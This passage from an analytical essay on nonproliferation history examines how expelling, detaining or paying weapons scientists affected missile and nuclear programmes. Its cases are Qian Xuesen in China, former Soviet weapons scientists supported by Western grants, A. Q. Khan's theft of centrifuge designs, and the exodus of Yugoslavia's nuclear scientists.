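Without Qian, China's missiles would more plausibly have been delayed by a year or two, though this is a guess. China spent most of the 38 months between the September 1957 talks and the first flight of the copied missile learning from the Soviets and getting its factories to make the parts. Qian could not have shortened this work much by himself. He mattered more before the talks, when China had to decide what it wanted and set up an institute to receive it.

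This early work was more valuable because Soviet help did not last. If China had been ready for that help only in September 1958, it would have received less than two years of it instead of almost three, and from a government that was already losing interest. A one-year delay at the start could therefore have set the missile program back by more than a year. But the Soviets had political reasons for helping China that did not depend on Qian, and Beijing could have sent someone else. Qian's delegation included Tu Shou'e, another engineer trained at MIT.

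The nuclear-armed missile test of 1966 would probably also have come later. The Dongfeng-2 first flew successfully less than four months before the first bomb test, so a four-month delay would have put that flight after the bomb test. The length of the delay to the 1966 test depends on how long the warhead took, since the 1964 bomb still had to be made small enough to fit on a missile.

The American government released Qian when he was about to become useful to China. He would have been less useful during the five years it held him, because China was fighting in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and had no Soviet missiles to copy until 1957. Keeping him for another five years might have delayed China's missile programme more than the first five did. American officials could not have known this in 1955, and they would have had to weigh any delay against getting Americans out of Chinese prisons.

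### Kimball's verdict

Dan Kimball, who was Under Secretary of the Navy when Qian lost his clearance and later became Secretary, supposedly called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The quotation is hard to trace. The Los Angeles Times' *One year ago* (2010) credits it to the magazine Aviation Week. *The American Promise*, a history textbook, gives a longer version, in which Kimball adds that Qian was no more a Communist than Kimball himself, but dates it only as "later". According to the South China Morning Post, Kimball "reportedly" opposed Qian's departure with the words "Wherever he goes, he equals five divisions".

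Even if Kimball said all of this, it is the opinion of an official who had argued for keeping Qian and lost. It contains no estimate of what China gained. The longer version also quotes him as saying "we forced him to go", which omits the five years when the government prevented Qian from leaving.

Some Americans later overstated what Qian took with him. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing claimed he had worked on the Titan, an American intercontinental missile, and brought its technology to China. Aftergood (2008), a researcher on government secrecy, pointed out that the first Titan contract dates from October 1955, after Qian had left. According to The Space Review, the Cox Report, which came from a congressional inquiry, had cited this briefing as a source for allegations that Qian was a spy, although the briefing charts contain no such accusation.

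Weighed the same way as the other cases, Qian's expulsion was still a clear loss for the United States, which gave up an outstanding engineer to a rival. It is uncertain how much China gained.

### One expulsion or many returnees

In September 1999 the Chinese government honoured 23 scientists for their work on the country's atomic and hydrogen bombs, missiles and first satellite. Our China Story's *China commended "Two Bombs and One Satellite" scientists* lists their names. Their biographies show that 19 had studied abroad: ten in the United States, five in Britain, two in Germany, one in France and one in the Soviet Union. Two of the other four had worked abroad.

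Other scientists who had trained abroad influenced China's bomb much more than Qian Xuesen did. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical design, had a doctorate from Purdue University in Indiana. Qian Sanqiang, who built up China's nuclear research, had trained in Paris. Peng Huanwu and Cheng Kaijia had studied in Edinburgh under Max Born, one of the physicists Germany dismissed in 1933. Germany's expulsions thus contributed indirectly to China's bomb programme, which nobody had thought of at the time.

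A government chose the list decades later, so it is not a random sample. Talented Chinese students of the 1930s and 1940s often went abroad because the best training was there, and some of the people listed might have done well without foreign training. The list also leaves out the thousands of engineers trained in China. Still, it is hard to argue from this list that everything depended on Qian alone.

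American restrictions came too late for most of the ten who had studied in the United States. Six were back in China by 1951, including Deng, who left in the same month that officials seized Qian's baggage. The American government had helped such students go home. According to the State Department's *Telegram 2293 to New Delhi* (1956), the government paid travel costs for 771 Chinese returning to the mainland between 1949 and 1955, and provided just over 80 percent of this help in the first two years.

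Of the about 150 people the government later kept from leaving, only 39 chose to go once they were free to, according to the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, an American group that studied student exchanges. The few who left could still matter. Chen Nengkuan, a metallurgist with a doctorate from Yale, went home in 1955 and took charge of research on the explosives for China's first atomic bomb. The Defense Department's 1954 review had singled out only Qian.

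## Paying former Soviet weapons scientists to stay put

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, its weapons scientists lost most of their income and could leave much more easily. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group would hire them. The United States had earlier tried to keep talent from rivals by bringing in German specialists and detaining Chinese ones. This time it mainly paid scientists to stay where they were, in what had until recently been its chief rival.

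Ball and Gerber report in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* that state funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and that some scientists went on hunger strike. Senior scientists were soon earning less than $50 a month, according to *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) by Glenn Schweitzer, a former executive director of the main Western programme to support them.

Experts disagreed about how many of these people mattered. In the early 1990s, the usual figure in Washington was about 500 people thought capable of leading a weapons programme: 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists, and 100 in chemical and biological weapons. Schweitzer thought this figure far too low, because most countries of concern already had leaders but lacked specialists who could fill particular technical gaps and engineers who had turned designs into working weapons. He estimated that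 60,000 people had such skills, half of them from the aerospace industry. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) gives a similar total, but its numbers came from Schweitzer's organisation, so they do not confirm his.

Which policy makes sense depends partly on whether it has to cover 500 people or 60,000. The United States could have found visas and jobs for 500, as it had for the Germans of Operation Paperclip. Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999) raises the question of why the United States did not simply bring the Russians over. Moving 60,000 people and their families would have been a much larger undertaking.

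There were buyers for former Soviet weapons expertise. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from a Hong Kong company that claimed to have files on hundreds of former Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear experts willing to work abroad. In 1998 two American journalists reported that Iranian recruiters had visited former biological weapons institutes around Moscow and offered salaries of $5,000 a month. Many Russian scientists earned about $7,000 a year at the time, according to Government Executive. Some scientists sought buyers themselves. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, recalled offering his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992.

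### The missile designers at the airport

In October 1992, security officers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport detained more than 60 Russian missile specialists who were on their way to North Korea. They came from the Makeyev design centre in the Urals, which built missiles for submarines and was cutting its budget. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* treats these facts as undisputed.

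Another account, on the news site IOL, dates the arrests to the summer of 1993 and includes family members in the total. The earlier date is probably right, because on 12 February 1993 the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Proliferation Issues* (1993), an American digest of the foreign press, listed a Russian report about defence workers trying to go to North Korea.

It is much less clear who got through. IOL reports that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the scientists reached North Korea and offered blueprints and advice. *North Korea's nuclear and missile programs*, a scholarly history, reports that the physicist Anatoliy Rubtsov began the recruitment and that it eventually involved as many as 60 scientists. That is close to the number stopped at the airport, so the figure may refer to people who agreed to go rather than people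 who arrived.

Missile experts also disagree about what the Russians contributed. Robert Schmucker, a German propulsion engineer, told the Los Angeles Times that North Korea's missile was "a complete Russian system". The American analyst John Pike agreed that the design was Russian but thought the evidence of continuing help ended in the early 1990s. Schiller (2019) argues in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* that Russian engineers appear to have supported the programme directly. *North Korea's nuclear and missile programs* puts more weight on North Korea's own investment in institutes and factories, without which foreign designs and advice would have been little use.

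The dates suggest that stopping the group did not much delay the Nodong, North Korea's main missile of the period. North Korea began work on it in 1988 and flew one in May 1993, seven months after the arrests. Russian engineers may have helped, but only after the project had begun.

The Makeyev group might have mattered more to a later missile, the Musudan, which appears to use the engine and many design features of a Makeyev submarine missile. IOL dates a successful test to June 2016. If the design reached North Korea in the early 1990s, more than twenty years passed before that test, perhaps because too few people who understood the missile came with the drawings. But North Korea also suspended long-range tests for several years and had other missiles to work on, so the airport police probably weren't responsible for the whole delay.

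North Korea may have received some of the help without any Russians moving there. European customs officers seized missile parts that North Korea was exporting, and some had Cyrillic markings. If North Korea was buying finished components from Russian factories, stopping engineers at the airport did not affect that trade.

### The Center and its grants

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the largest programme aimed at the scientists themselves, the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. The Arms Control Association describes it as part of a wider American effort, often called Nunn-Lugar after two senators, that also paid to dismantle weapons and guard dangerous materials.

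The Center gave competitive grants to teams of scientists for civilian research, preferably with commercial uses. Each team had to include some weapons researchers. Most projects lasted one or two years and paid participants a steady salary. The Center also paid for conference travel, training and help with patents.

By December 2007 the Center had funded 2,578 projects involving 69,218 participants, at a cost of $785.2 million, according to *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008). That is about $305,000 per project and $11,300 per participant, spread over as much as fourteen years. Salaries were lower still, because projects also had to buy equipment and supplies. Not all participants were weapons scientists, and the total covers other former Soviet republics besides Russia. So the Center did not necessarily reach all of Schweitzer's 60,000, even though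 it had more participants than that.

Other programmes had similar aims. The US Energy Department ran the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention and the Nuclear Cities Initiative, and the financier George Soros funded grants that were also open to civilian scientists. In the mid-1990s, about 8,000 Russian researchers were also working on contracts for the US Defense and Energy Departments, according to an estimate that Schweitzer thought accurate. Some Russian officials saw these contracts as a form of brain drain, because the knowledge went to the United States even though the scientists stayed in Russia.

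The grants were short because both governments expected the Russian state or private companies to take over the salaries within a few years. By 1999 this had not happened. Schweitzer writes that most projects were too close to basic research to attract investors, and that many ended when the first grant did. The programme then had to keep paying the scientists or let them return to the situation that had caused concern.

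### Russia's own controls

Russia also used its own controls alongside foreign grants. A 1996 law let the government stop people who had known state secrets from going abroad for five years after their last access, and for up to ten years in some cases. The main nuclear weapons laboratories were in closed cities, fenced towns that outsiders needed a permit to enter. The security services watched the specialists and their foreign contacts.

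These controls seem to have been fairly effective at preventing unauthorized leaks. Schweitzer found few documented cases of nuclear specialists giving away secrets in breach of the rules, and he thought few scientists still working in sensitive laboratories would answer a foreign approach without official permission. But exit controls only keep knowledge from another country if the government running them wants to. Schweitzer warned that officials might relax the rules if the price was right, and Russia was itself negotiating nuclear contracts with Iran in the early 1990s.

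Weapons scientists were also more likely than other Russian scientists to keep their jobs. The staff at Arzamas-16, the most famous Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, fell from about 25,000 in the 1980s to 20,000 in the mid-1990s, according to the National Research Council. Russian science as a whole had lost about half its people by then.

### Asking the scientists

For about ten years, little systematic evidence supported the case for the grants. Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber then ran a survey for the US State Department, which wanted to know whether the Center was working. A Russian polling company interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been turned down, and 38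 percent had never applied.

Ball and Gerber report that 21 percent of the scientists interviewed said they would consider moving to countries such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. The share was 12 percent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among the others. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Those who had worked on weapons were neither more nor less willing than the rest.

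Ball concluded that "the programs work". In a peer-reviewed version, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber also judged the programmes a success overall, but warned that a fifth of the scientists would still consider moving to a rogue state.

The gap between 12 and 25 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the gap's standard error would be about 3 percentage points in a simple random sample, and the 13-point gap is about four times that. Sampling by institute and weighting the answers widen the true margin of error, but probably not enough to account for the gap.

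A more serious problem is that the grants did not go to scientists at random. Scientists with friends in the West, good English and a wish to work with Americans were probably more likely to win Western grants, and less likely to want to live in North Korea whether or not they won one. Suppose that 5 percent of these well-connected scientists would consider going, compared with 30 percent of everyone else, and that grants change nobody's mind. If 72 percent of grant holders are well connected but only 20 percent of scientists without grants are, then 12 percent of grant holders and 25 percent of the others would consider going, which are the figures Ball and Gerber found.

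*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* provides some evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that better scientists win grants and have less reason to leave. If that alone explained the gap, winners of Russian grants should also have been less willing to go, but according to the paper's abstract, Russian grants made no difference. Russian grants were usually small, however, and selection by ties to the West could still explain the result.

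Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants would have been a better test, because both groups had wanted Western money. The Center had given the researchers lists of both groups. But the 25 percent figure combines rejected applicants with people who never applied. Only about 70 of the 602 had been rejected, which is too few for a precise comparison.

The sample also missed many of the people who mattered most. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so the survey left out the nuclear weapons laboratories. Gerber and Ball report that interviewers had to replace 130 scientists from the original sample who were working abroad or far away. Anyone who had already gone to Iran would have been among those replaced. In 2004 a second round reached 600 scientists at eleven closed biological institutes, but the institutes insisted that their own employees conduct the interviews.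 Gerber and Ball did not trust those answers enough to analyse them in their article.

People may also not have answered candidly. The interviewers told them they were evaluating Western programmes, which gave grant holders a reason to say what the sponsors wanted to hear. Some people without grants may have exaggerated their willingness to leave, and others may have hidden it from an interviewer who had come to their workplace.

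Many people who would consider a move never make one. If 21 percent of Schweitzer's 60,000 specialists had been willing to consider it, that would be 12,600 people, far more than the number shown to have moved. The question also did not mention weapons, so some respondents may have been thinking of a civilian post at a university in Tehran.

The cost of keeping one specialist at home is unknown, even on a favourable reading of the survey. If the grants caused the whole 13-point gap, and had the same effect across all 69,218 participants, they made about 9,000 people unwilling to consider such a move, at about $87,000 each. Hardly any of the 9,000 would have gone, so the cost per departure prevented would be many times higher. That might still be a good price if one of those who would have left was an engineer whom a weapons programme badly needed.

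### Why so few left

The predicted exodus did not happen. From 1990 to 1993, slightly more than 2,000 people a year emigrated from Russia's whole science sector, including support staff. The National Research Council reports that only 74 of 35,000 Russian emigrants in the second half of 1992 had advanced degrees in any field. Official statistics were poor, but they show no sign of a mass departure of weapons scientists.

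The Center paid no grants until 1994, after the worst collapse in scientists' pay, which weakens the view that the grants prevented an exodus. News of the plan may have persuaded some scientists to wait, and many expected the crisis to pass anyway. But something other than grants was keeping most of them in Russia in 1992 and 1993.

One explanation is that scientists who wanted more money could earn it without emigrating. Tens of thousands left their laboratories to become traders, repairmen or businessmen in Russian cities. Schweitzer estimates that more than 95 percent of researchers looking for a new profession stayed in Russia. Those who emigrated went mainly to the United States, Israel and Europe, where life was easier and the science usually better. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere,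 according to Issues in Science and Technology, though nobody knows how many went to countries of concern.

Loyalty probably helped too. Most of the scientists in the survey felt a duty to put Russia's interests before their own, and a majority approved of restrictions on weapons researchers working abroad. An Iranian or North Korean missile might one day threaten Russia, so a patriotic engineer had a reason to turn down an offer even if he was poor. But Gerber and Ball recall that in a focus group of physicists who had received money from the Center, one compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever the client will pay for.

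Counting emigrants also misses the easiest ways to sell expertise. In the early 1990s Schweitzer thought secrets were most likely to leak on short, officially approved trips. He reports that about 4,000 Russian researchers were working abroad on contracts of more than three months in 1996, and guesses that several hundred of them were in countries that worried the West, though not necessarily all working on weapons. Other scientists could advise a foreign client by telephone or email without leaving their institutes, perhaps while drawing a salary from the Center.

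Countries seeking weapons expertise could also send students to Russia, which Parrish and Robinson (2000) call "brain drain through training". In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg on national security grounds, and Parrish and Robinson knew of other cases. Neither grants nor exit controls could stop this, because the teachers stayed in Russia. A state would have to control who could study, as the United Nations later tried to do with North Koreans.

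The grants probably kept some people from taking such work, because a scientist with a salary and a project has less need for a secret client. They also gave Western officials a reason to visit institutes that had long been closed to them, which was useful whether or not anyone had planned to leave. The Center was cheap compared with almost any weapons programme, costing several governments less than $60 million a year between them, so even a modest effect would have justified the money. There is no good evidence that the effect was large, and no basis for estimating how long the grants delayed any foreign weapons programme.

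### After Russia left the Center

Critics argued that the grants helped Russia keep its weapons institutes running. One critic told the Lincoln Daily News (2011) that supporting the institutes had probably undone whatever good the Center did. The money was for civilian research, but it paid people who might otherwise have left the field, and some of them also did military work. In the survey, 61 percent of scientists agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged more non-military research. This suggests a shift toward civilian work, though a laboratory can make that shift and still be able to make weapons.

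How much this matters depends on which country the United States wanted to hold back. Keeping a missile engineer busy in Russia was a success if the danger was Iran or North Korea, even if he kept his skills, but if the danger was Russia, the grant that paid him preserved a rival's talent. In 2011 a defender of the programme said that the United States and Russia were "not on the verge of war". Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes the critics' objection look stronger than it did then.

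Russia eventually decided that it no longer wanted the help, and President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree on leaving the Center on 11 August 2010. Schweitzer's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* reprints the decree and the diplomatic note on the withdrawal. Without Russia, the Center lost access to most of the people it had been set up to pay. It moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, in the mid-2010s and continued working, mostly in Central Asia and the Caucasus.

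## Foreign training and the bomb in Pakistan and Yugoslavia

Pakistan and Yugoslavia both relied on scientists who had trained or worked in Western Europe. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan pushed ahead with a bomb, and President Josip Broz Tito ordered one for Yugoslavia. Pakistan succeeded, with the help of designs that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had copied in the Netherlands. Yugoslavia made no significant progress, although the United States and the Soviet Union had both given it reactors and hundreds of its scientists had trained abroad.

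### How the centrifuge left the Soviet Union

The designs Khan copied were for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. The Manhattan Project had abandoned centrifuges because they kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, was one of the specialists who solved this problem in the Soviet Union.

The first reports to reach the West were unpromising. In 1955 the CIA interviewed a returned prisoner who had helped with the project. He had seen little progress, and one of the Germans had told him not to expect industry ever to use the method, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The Soviet Union released Zippe in the summer of 1956, and American intelligence agents intercepted him, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp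 in Physics Today (2008). Early the next year he briefed the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet machine was far simpler than anything the Americans or West Germans were developing. Zippe reproduced it at the University of Virginia from 1958 to 1960, largely from memory, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Soviet officials had expected their foreign specialists' knowledge to be out of date by the time they got home. For that to happen, other countries had to catch up in the meantime, and they had not done so in centrifuge technology. Zippe's work led to a new generation of machines in the United States and in Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, the three countries that formed the Urenco enrichment group.

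American officials had tried to stop centrifuge technology from spreading. The National Security Archive reports that in 1954 Brazil secretly sent chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges, and the occupation authorities refused to let a German firm sell Brazil any. Brazil still bought some within a few years. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff recommended secrecy and export safeguards, but the most advanced programme they knew of was West Germany's, which was unclassified. One commission official thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges.

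### What Khan took

Khan had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium, and in the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. After the Indian test he copied centrifuge blueprints for Pakistan. He also learned which European companies supplied the parts. In December 1975, as the Dutch authorities grew suspicious, he flew home from Amsterdam with his family, according to *Peddling Peril*, a history by the physicist David Albright. Pakistan based its first two types of centrifuge on early Urenco designs.

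The experience of Khan's later customers suggests that blueprints alone were of little use. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 but did not test a complete group of 164 linked machines until April 2006. Libya also bought from him, and gave up its programme without a bomb. Iraq turned Khan down because it feared a sting operation. It started its own programme in 1987, floundered, and then found several disaffected German engineers to help. By January 1991 it had built and tested a modified version of an old Urenco design.

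Iraq had people who knew the machines and took under four years to get that far, while Iran had the drawings and took much longer. This is only weak evidence that tacit knowledge is what a programme most needs, because Iran had to keep its work secret for most of those years and suspended parts of it under diplomatic pressure. Testing one machine is also much easier than running 164 together.

Khan had an advantage over his customers because he had worked in the industry whose drawings he took, but he could supply only part of what Pakistan needed. At a Wilson Center event, Albright said it was equally important to buy certain industrial materials without arousing suspicion. Pakistan bought equipment with civilian uses from various suppliers and within a few years had set up a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. The United States made only half-hearted attempts to stop or slow this because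 it had Cold War reasons for staying on good terms with Pakistan.

Pakistan's government paid for all of this, and the country's other engineers and scientists did most of the work. They had to build the plant, get thousands of machines to run together, supply them with uranium as a gas, and design a weapon. Centrifuge blueprints didn't help with most of these jobs.

### If the Dutch had barred Khan

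American estimates give a rough idea of how valuable Khan's knowledge was. In 1960 and again in 1964, analysts at the Union Carbide Nuclear Company estimated how long three classes of country would need to make highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. In the 1964 study, they distinguished countries that knew something of the American work from those that did not.

| Class of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without outside knowledge | 1964, with outside knowledge |
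|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with foreign help | not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

If Pakistan in 1975 was comparable to Brazil in 1964, outside knowledge saved it about two years. If it was closer to Egypt, it could not have built centrifuges at all without such help. Two years may be too low, because Khan brought detailed designs and a list of suppliers as well as general knowledge of American work. But machine tools had improved since 1964, which made it easier to build centrifuges without him.

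A delay of this length might not have changed the date of Pakistan's first test. Pakistan had highly enriched uranium in the 1980s but did not test a bomb until May 1998, just after India tested again. Pakistan's leaders chose the date for political reasons. Khan's absence would instead have delayed the point at which they could build a bomb.

Barring Khan does well on Fearon's test. The political scientist Jacques Hymans summarises Albright's research as indicating that Khan's spying would have ended almost as soon as it began if his Dutch employers had followed their own basic security rules. Keeping him away from the blueprints would not have required keeping him out of a university. Banning Pakistani students to stop Khan would have been as blunt a remedy as banning refugees to stop Klaus Fuchs.

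Stopping Khan would also have done more than slow down Pakistan, because he went on to sell Pakistani designs and second-hand parts to Iran and Libya and was reportedly in contact with North Korea. Nobody in the Netherlands in 1975 could have foreseen that, but his case is one of the few in which stopping a single person might have affected several countries' programmes. Someone else might still have stolen the designs later.

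### Yugoslavia's scientists

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under the name Atoms for Peace. Critics have complained since the 1960s that such aid helps countries build bombs. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that it can also hinder bomb programs, because it connects scientists in poorer countries with colleagues abroad and so makes those scientists harder for their governments to control.

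He takes his terms from the economist Albert Hirschman, who said that people in a failing organisation can stay loyal, complain ("voice") or leave ("exit"). Foreign ties affect all three choices. A scientist with an international reputation gives up more by staying loyal to a weapons project, because he would have to stop publishing and do work that colleagues abroad disapprove of. Complaining becomes safer when he has famous friends who will protest if the government punishes him. Leaving becomes easier because foreign laboratories already know whom they want to hire.

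Hymans chose Yugoslavia because it ought to have been a hard case for this argument. The Soviet Union agreed in 1956 to build it a research reactor and helped with a smaller one for training. The United States offered another reactor in 1960 and provided experimental-scale equipment for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and Norway trained Yugoslavs to do the extraction. The Yugoslavs produced their first small quantities of plutonium in 1966. A 1964 American estimate listed Yugoslavia among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to.

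By then many of the people who would have made them had gone. Dragoljub Jovanović, one of the founders of Yugoslav nuclear research, fell out with the director of the main institute, at Vinča in Serbia, and told his best students to leave the country while they were young. Several, including his son, did so on scholarships connected with Western nuclear aid. Seven men led the country's three nuclear institutes in the programme's first decade. Six had resigned by 1961, and four of them had left Yugoslavia. The seventh resigned and emigrated in 1964.

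Trying to keep scientists from leaving sometimes drove them away. At the institute in Ljubljana, a new director refused to let the physicist Bogdan Povh attend even foreign conferences. Povh, who had trained in California and had never thought of emigrating, left for Germany on a tourist visa in 1962. He later directed the Max Planck Institute for Nuclear Physics in Heidelberg.

Others stayed and resisted, including Ivan Supek, the founder of the Zagreb institute, who had studied under Heisenberg and wanted to keep his staff out of weapons work. In 1955 the government ordered the institute to design a reactor that could make plutonium, but the design did not get far. Supek cultivated friends abroad because he thought being well known would make him hard to remove. One was Victor Weisskopf, who had worked at Los Alamos and by then headed the European physics laboratory CERN. Supek lost his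 post as director in 1958 but kept a seat on the nuclear commission's scientific council, where he opposed the government's plans until 1962.

Dragoslav Popović is a harder case for critics of nuclear aid. While training in Norway from 1952 to 1954, he published measurements of uranium-235 that the nuclear powers had kept secret, and analysts have cited him as an example of how naive such aid was. He turned down a permanent job in Norway and went home. But in 1961 he became director of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and he helped persuade Yugoslavia to accept the agency's inspections.

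When Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, little was left of the programme that would have to build it. Ivo Slaus, the acting director in Zagreb, thought the order was either a "megalomaniac idea" or a diplomatic bluff. Less than a month later he left for a previously planned research visit to the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The secret project lasted until 1987 and made essentially no progress while Tito was alive.

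### How much the departures explain

Hymans says Yugoslavia's programme failed mainly because of bad management, and that foreign ties sped up its collapse. He does not claim that Yugoslavia would have had a bomb if its scientists had stayed, but even his weaker claim has problems.

The largest wave of departures came after the decline had begun. The government opened the borders to emigrants around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966. In 1968 French visitors reported that a fifth of Vinča's scientific staff were working abroad. These departures may have been a result of the programme's decline rather than a cause. The early departures, from the mid-1950s to 1962, are better evidence that emigration harmed the programme, because the budget was still generous. But Hymans attributes most of the senior departures in that period to political infighting, and argues that foreign contacts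 made it easier for those scientists to leave.

Tito also held the programme back himself. In 1961 an order, apparently from him, halted talks about a reactor for making bomb-grade plutonium. As far as anyone knows, a shortage of physicists did not force him to do this.

Yugoslavia's nuclear research began with people who had trained abroad. Jovanović and Pavle Savić, Vinča's first director, had worked at Marie Curie's institute in Paris, and the founders of the other two institutes had doctorates from Berlin and Leipzig. Hymans treats these ties as part of the starting point because they came before Atoms for Peace. That is fair when judging the effect of one aid policy, but the ties are also evidence that foreign training helps a country towards a bomb. They also mean that Supek and his colleagues would have had friends abroad without any nuclear aid.

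I find it hard to dispute the narrower point that expensive hardware did not make up for losing the people who could use it. A French visitor to Vinča in 1961 described a jumble of equipment bought without a coherent plan. Yugoslavia lost metallurgists as well as physicists, and a bomb programme needs both. By 1970, 34 percent of the country's most highly qualified metallurgists were working abroad, mostly because Western European companies had recruited them.

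### What the statistics show

Hymans studied only one country, and he accepts that India used civilian nuclear aid to get a bomb sooner. Statistical studies cover many more countries, but they disagree. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries. It found that countries receiving such aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation projects. It found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into fuel and deal with it after use, were more likely to pursue weapons.

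Other researchers got different results. Matthew Kroenig blames only sensitive aid, such as the technology for extracting plutonium. Philipp Bleek used hazard models, which estimate how various factors change a country's chance of taking a step, such as acquiring a bomb, in a given year. His results supported neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig, and in some models countries that received aid were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe aid could have this effect and suspected he had left out another factor. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously.

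Fuhrmann's result could also arise because countries that want a bomb have an extra reason to ask for reactors and training. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want a bomb, that 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90 receive aid, and that half of the countries that want a bomb start a programme whether or not they get aid. Then 4 of the 35 recipients start a programme, compared with 1 of the 65 other countries. Recipients are more than seven times as likely to start a programme, although the aid had no effect. Researchers can adjust for threats and wealth, but a government's private ambitions are much harder to measure.

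So few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two can change the results on which countries succeed. Counting agreements also reveals little about people, because an agreement to supply a reactor and an agreement to send fifty students abroad each count as one, and the count doesn't show how many of the students went home.

### When training abroad helps the home country

Whether a country gains from sending its scientists abroad depends on how many return and how much more useful they have become. If a share *s* stay abroad, and training makes each returnee *k* times as useful as before, the country comes out ahead when

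(1 − *s*) × *k* > 1

Hymans cites figures showing that 73.5 percent of new PhDs on temporary visas in the United States in 2008 said they intended to stay. At that rate, the home country would break even only if training made each returnee almost four times as useful as they would have been without it. The figure covers all subjects and measures intentions, so it is only a rough guide to what nuclear physicists would do.

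Yugoslavia needed much less than that. It sent 440 scientists abroad for specialised training in the 1950s, and more than half came back, so it would have gained even if training had only doubled their usefulness. Hymans thinks Yugoslavia failed to gain because many returnees had been unable to find a place in the West, and because Yugoslav institutes rarely gave the good ones suitable jobs. Jovan Jovanovich, a physicist who left Vinča in 1955, had wanted to go home but changed his mind when he saw how the institutes treated returnees.

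In Khan's case, *k* was enormous. He came back with designs that Pakistan could not have obtained by training people at home. One such person can outweigh hundreds who never return, so even a well-measured average is a poor guide to the danger. Hymans suggests that isolating scientists, as the United States has done with Iranians, may help an aspiring nuclear state keep its talent. For the same reason, his suggestion does not settle whom to admit to a centrifuge plant.

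### How many people a centrifuge programme needs

Denying a programme a few hundred specialists might cripple it if it needs thousands, but controls are much less likely to cripple one that needs only a few dozen. When Americans first thought about controls, they had in mind the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), writes that by the 1960s "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. He put the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

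His best evidence comes from the programme that followed Zippe's work in Virginia. The Atomic Energy Commission paid Union Carbide to build centrifuges based on the Soviet design, and within 15 months a team of at most 15 people had learned to make all the parts and run a group of linked machines. But the team had Zippe's results to work from and could buy from American industry, so its size shows how few people can do the work once somebody has shown them how. Union Carbide's analysts thought in 1964 that an advanced country without outside knowledge would need eight years to produce weapons material.

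*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, and that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. It draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. Kemp also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. By his count, 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports.

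Some of these countries, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong industries, so their success is weaker evidence of what a poor country could do. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the countries that caused most concern, takes nearly the opposite view, stating that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on buying abroad. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a country may buy abroad to save time even if it could eventually have made the same things itself. If Kemp has the dates right, Khan also stole his designs just as the barrier was starting to fall, when they were more useful than they would be to a country starting today.

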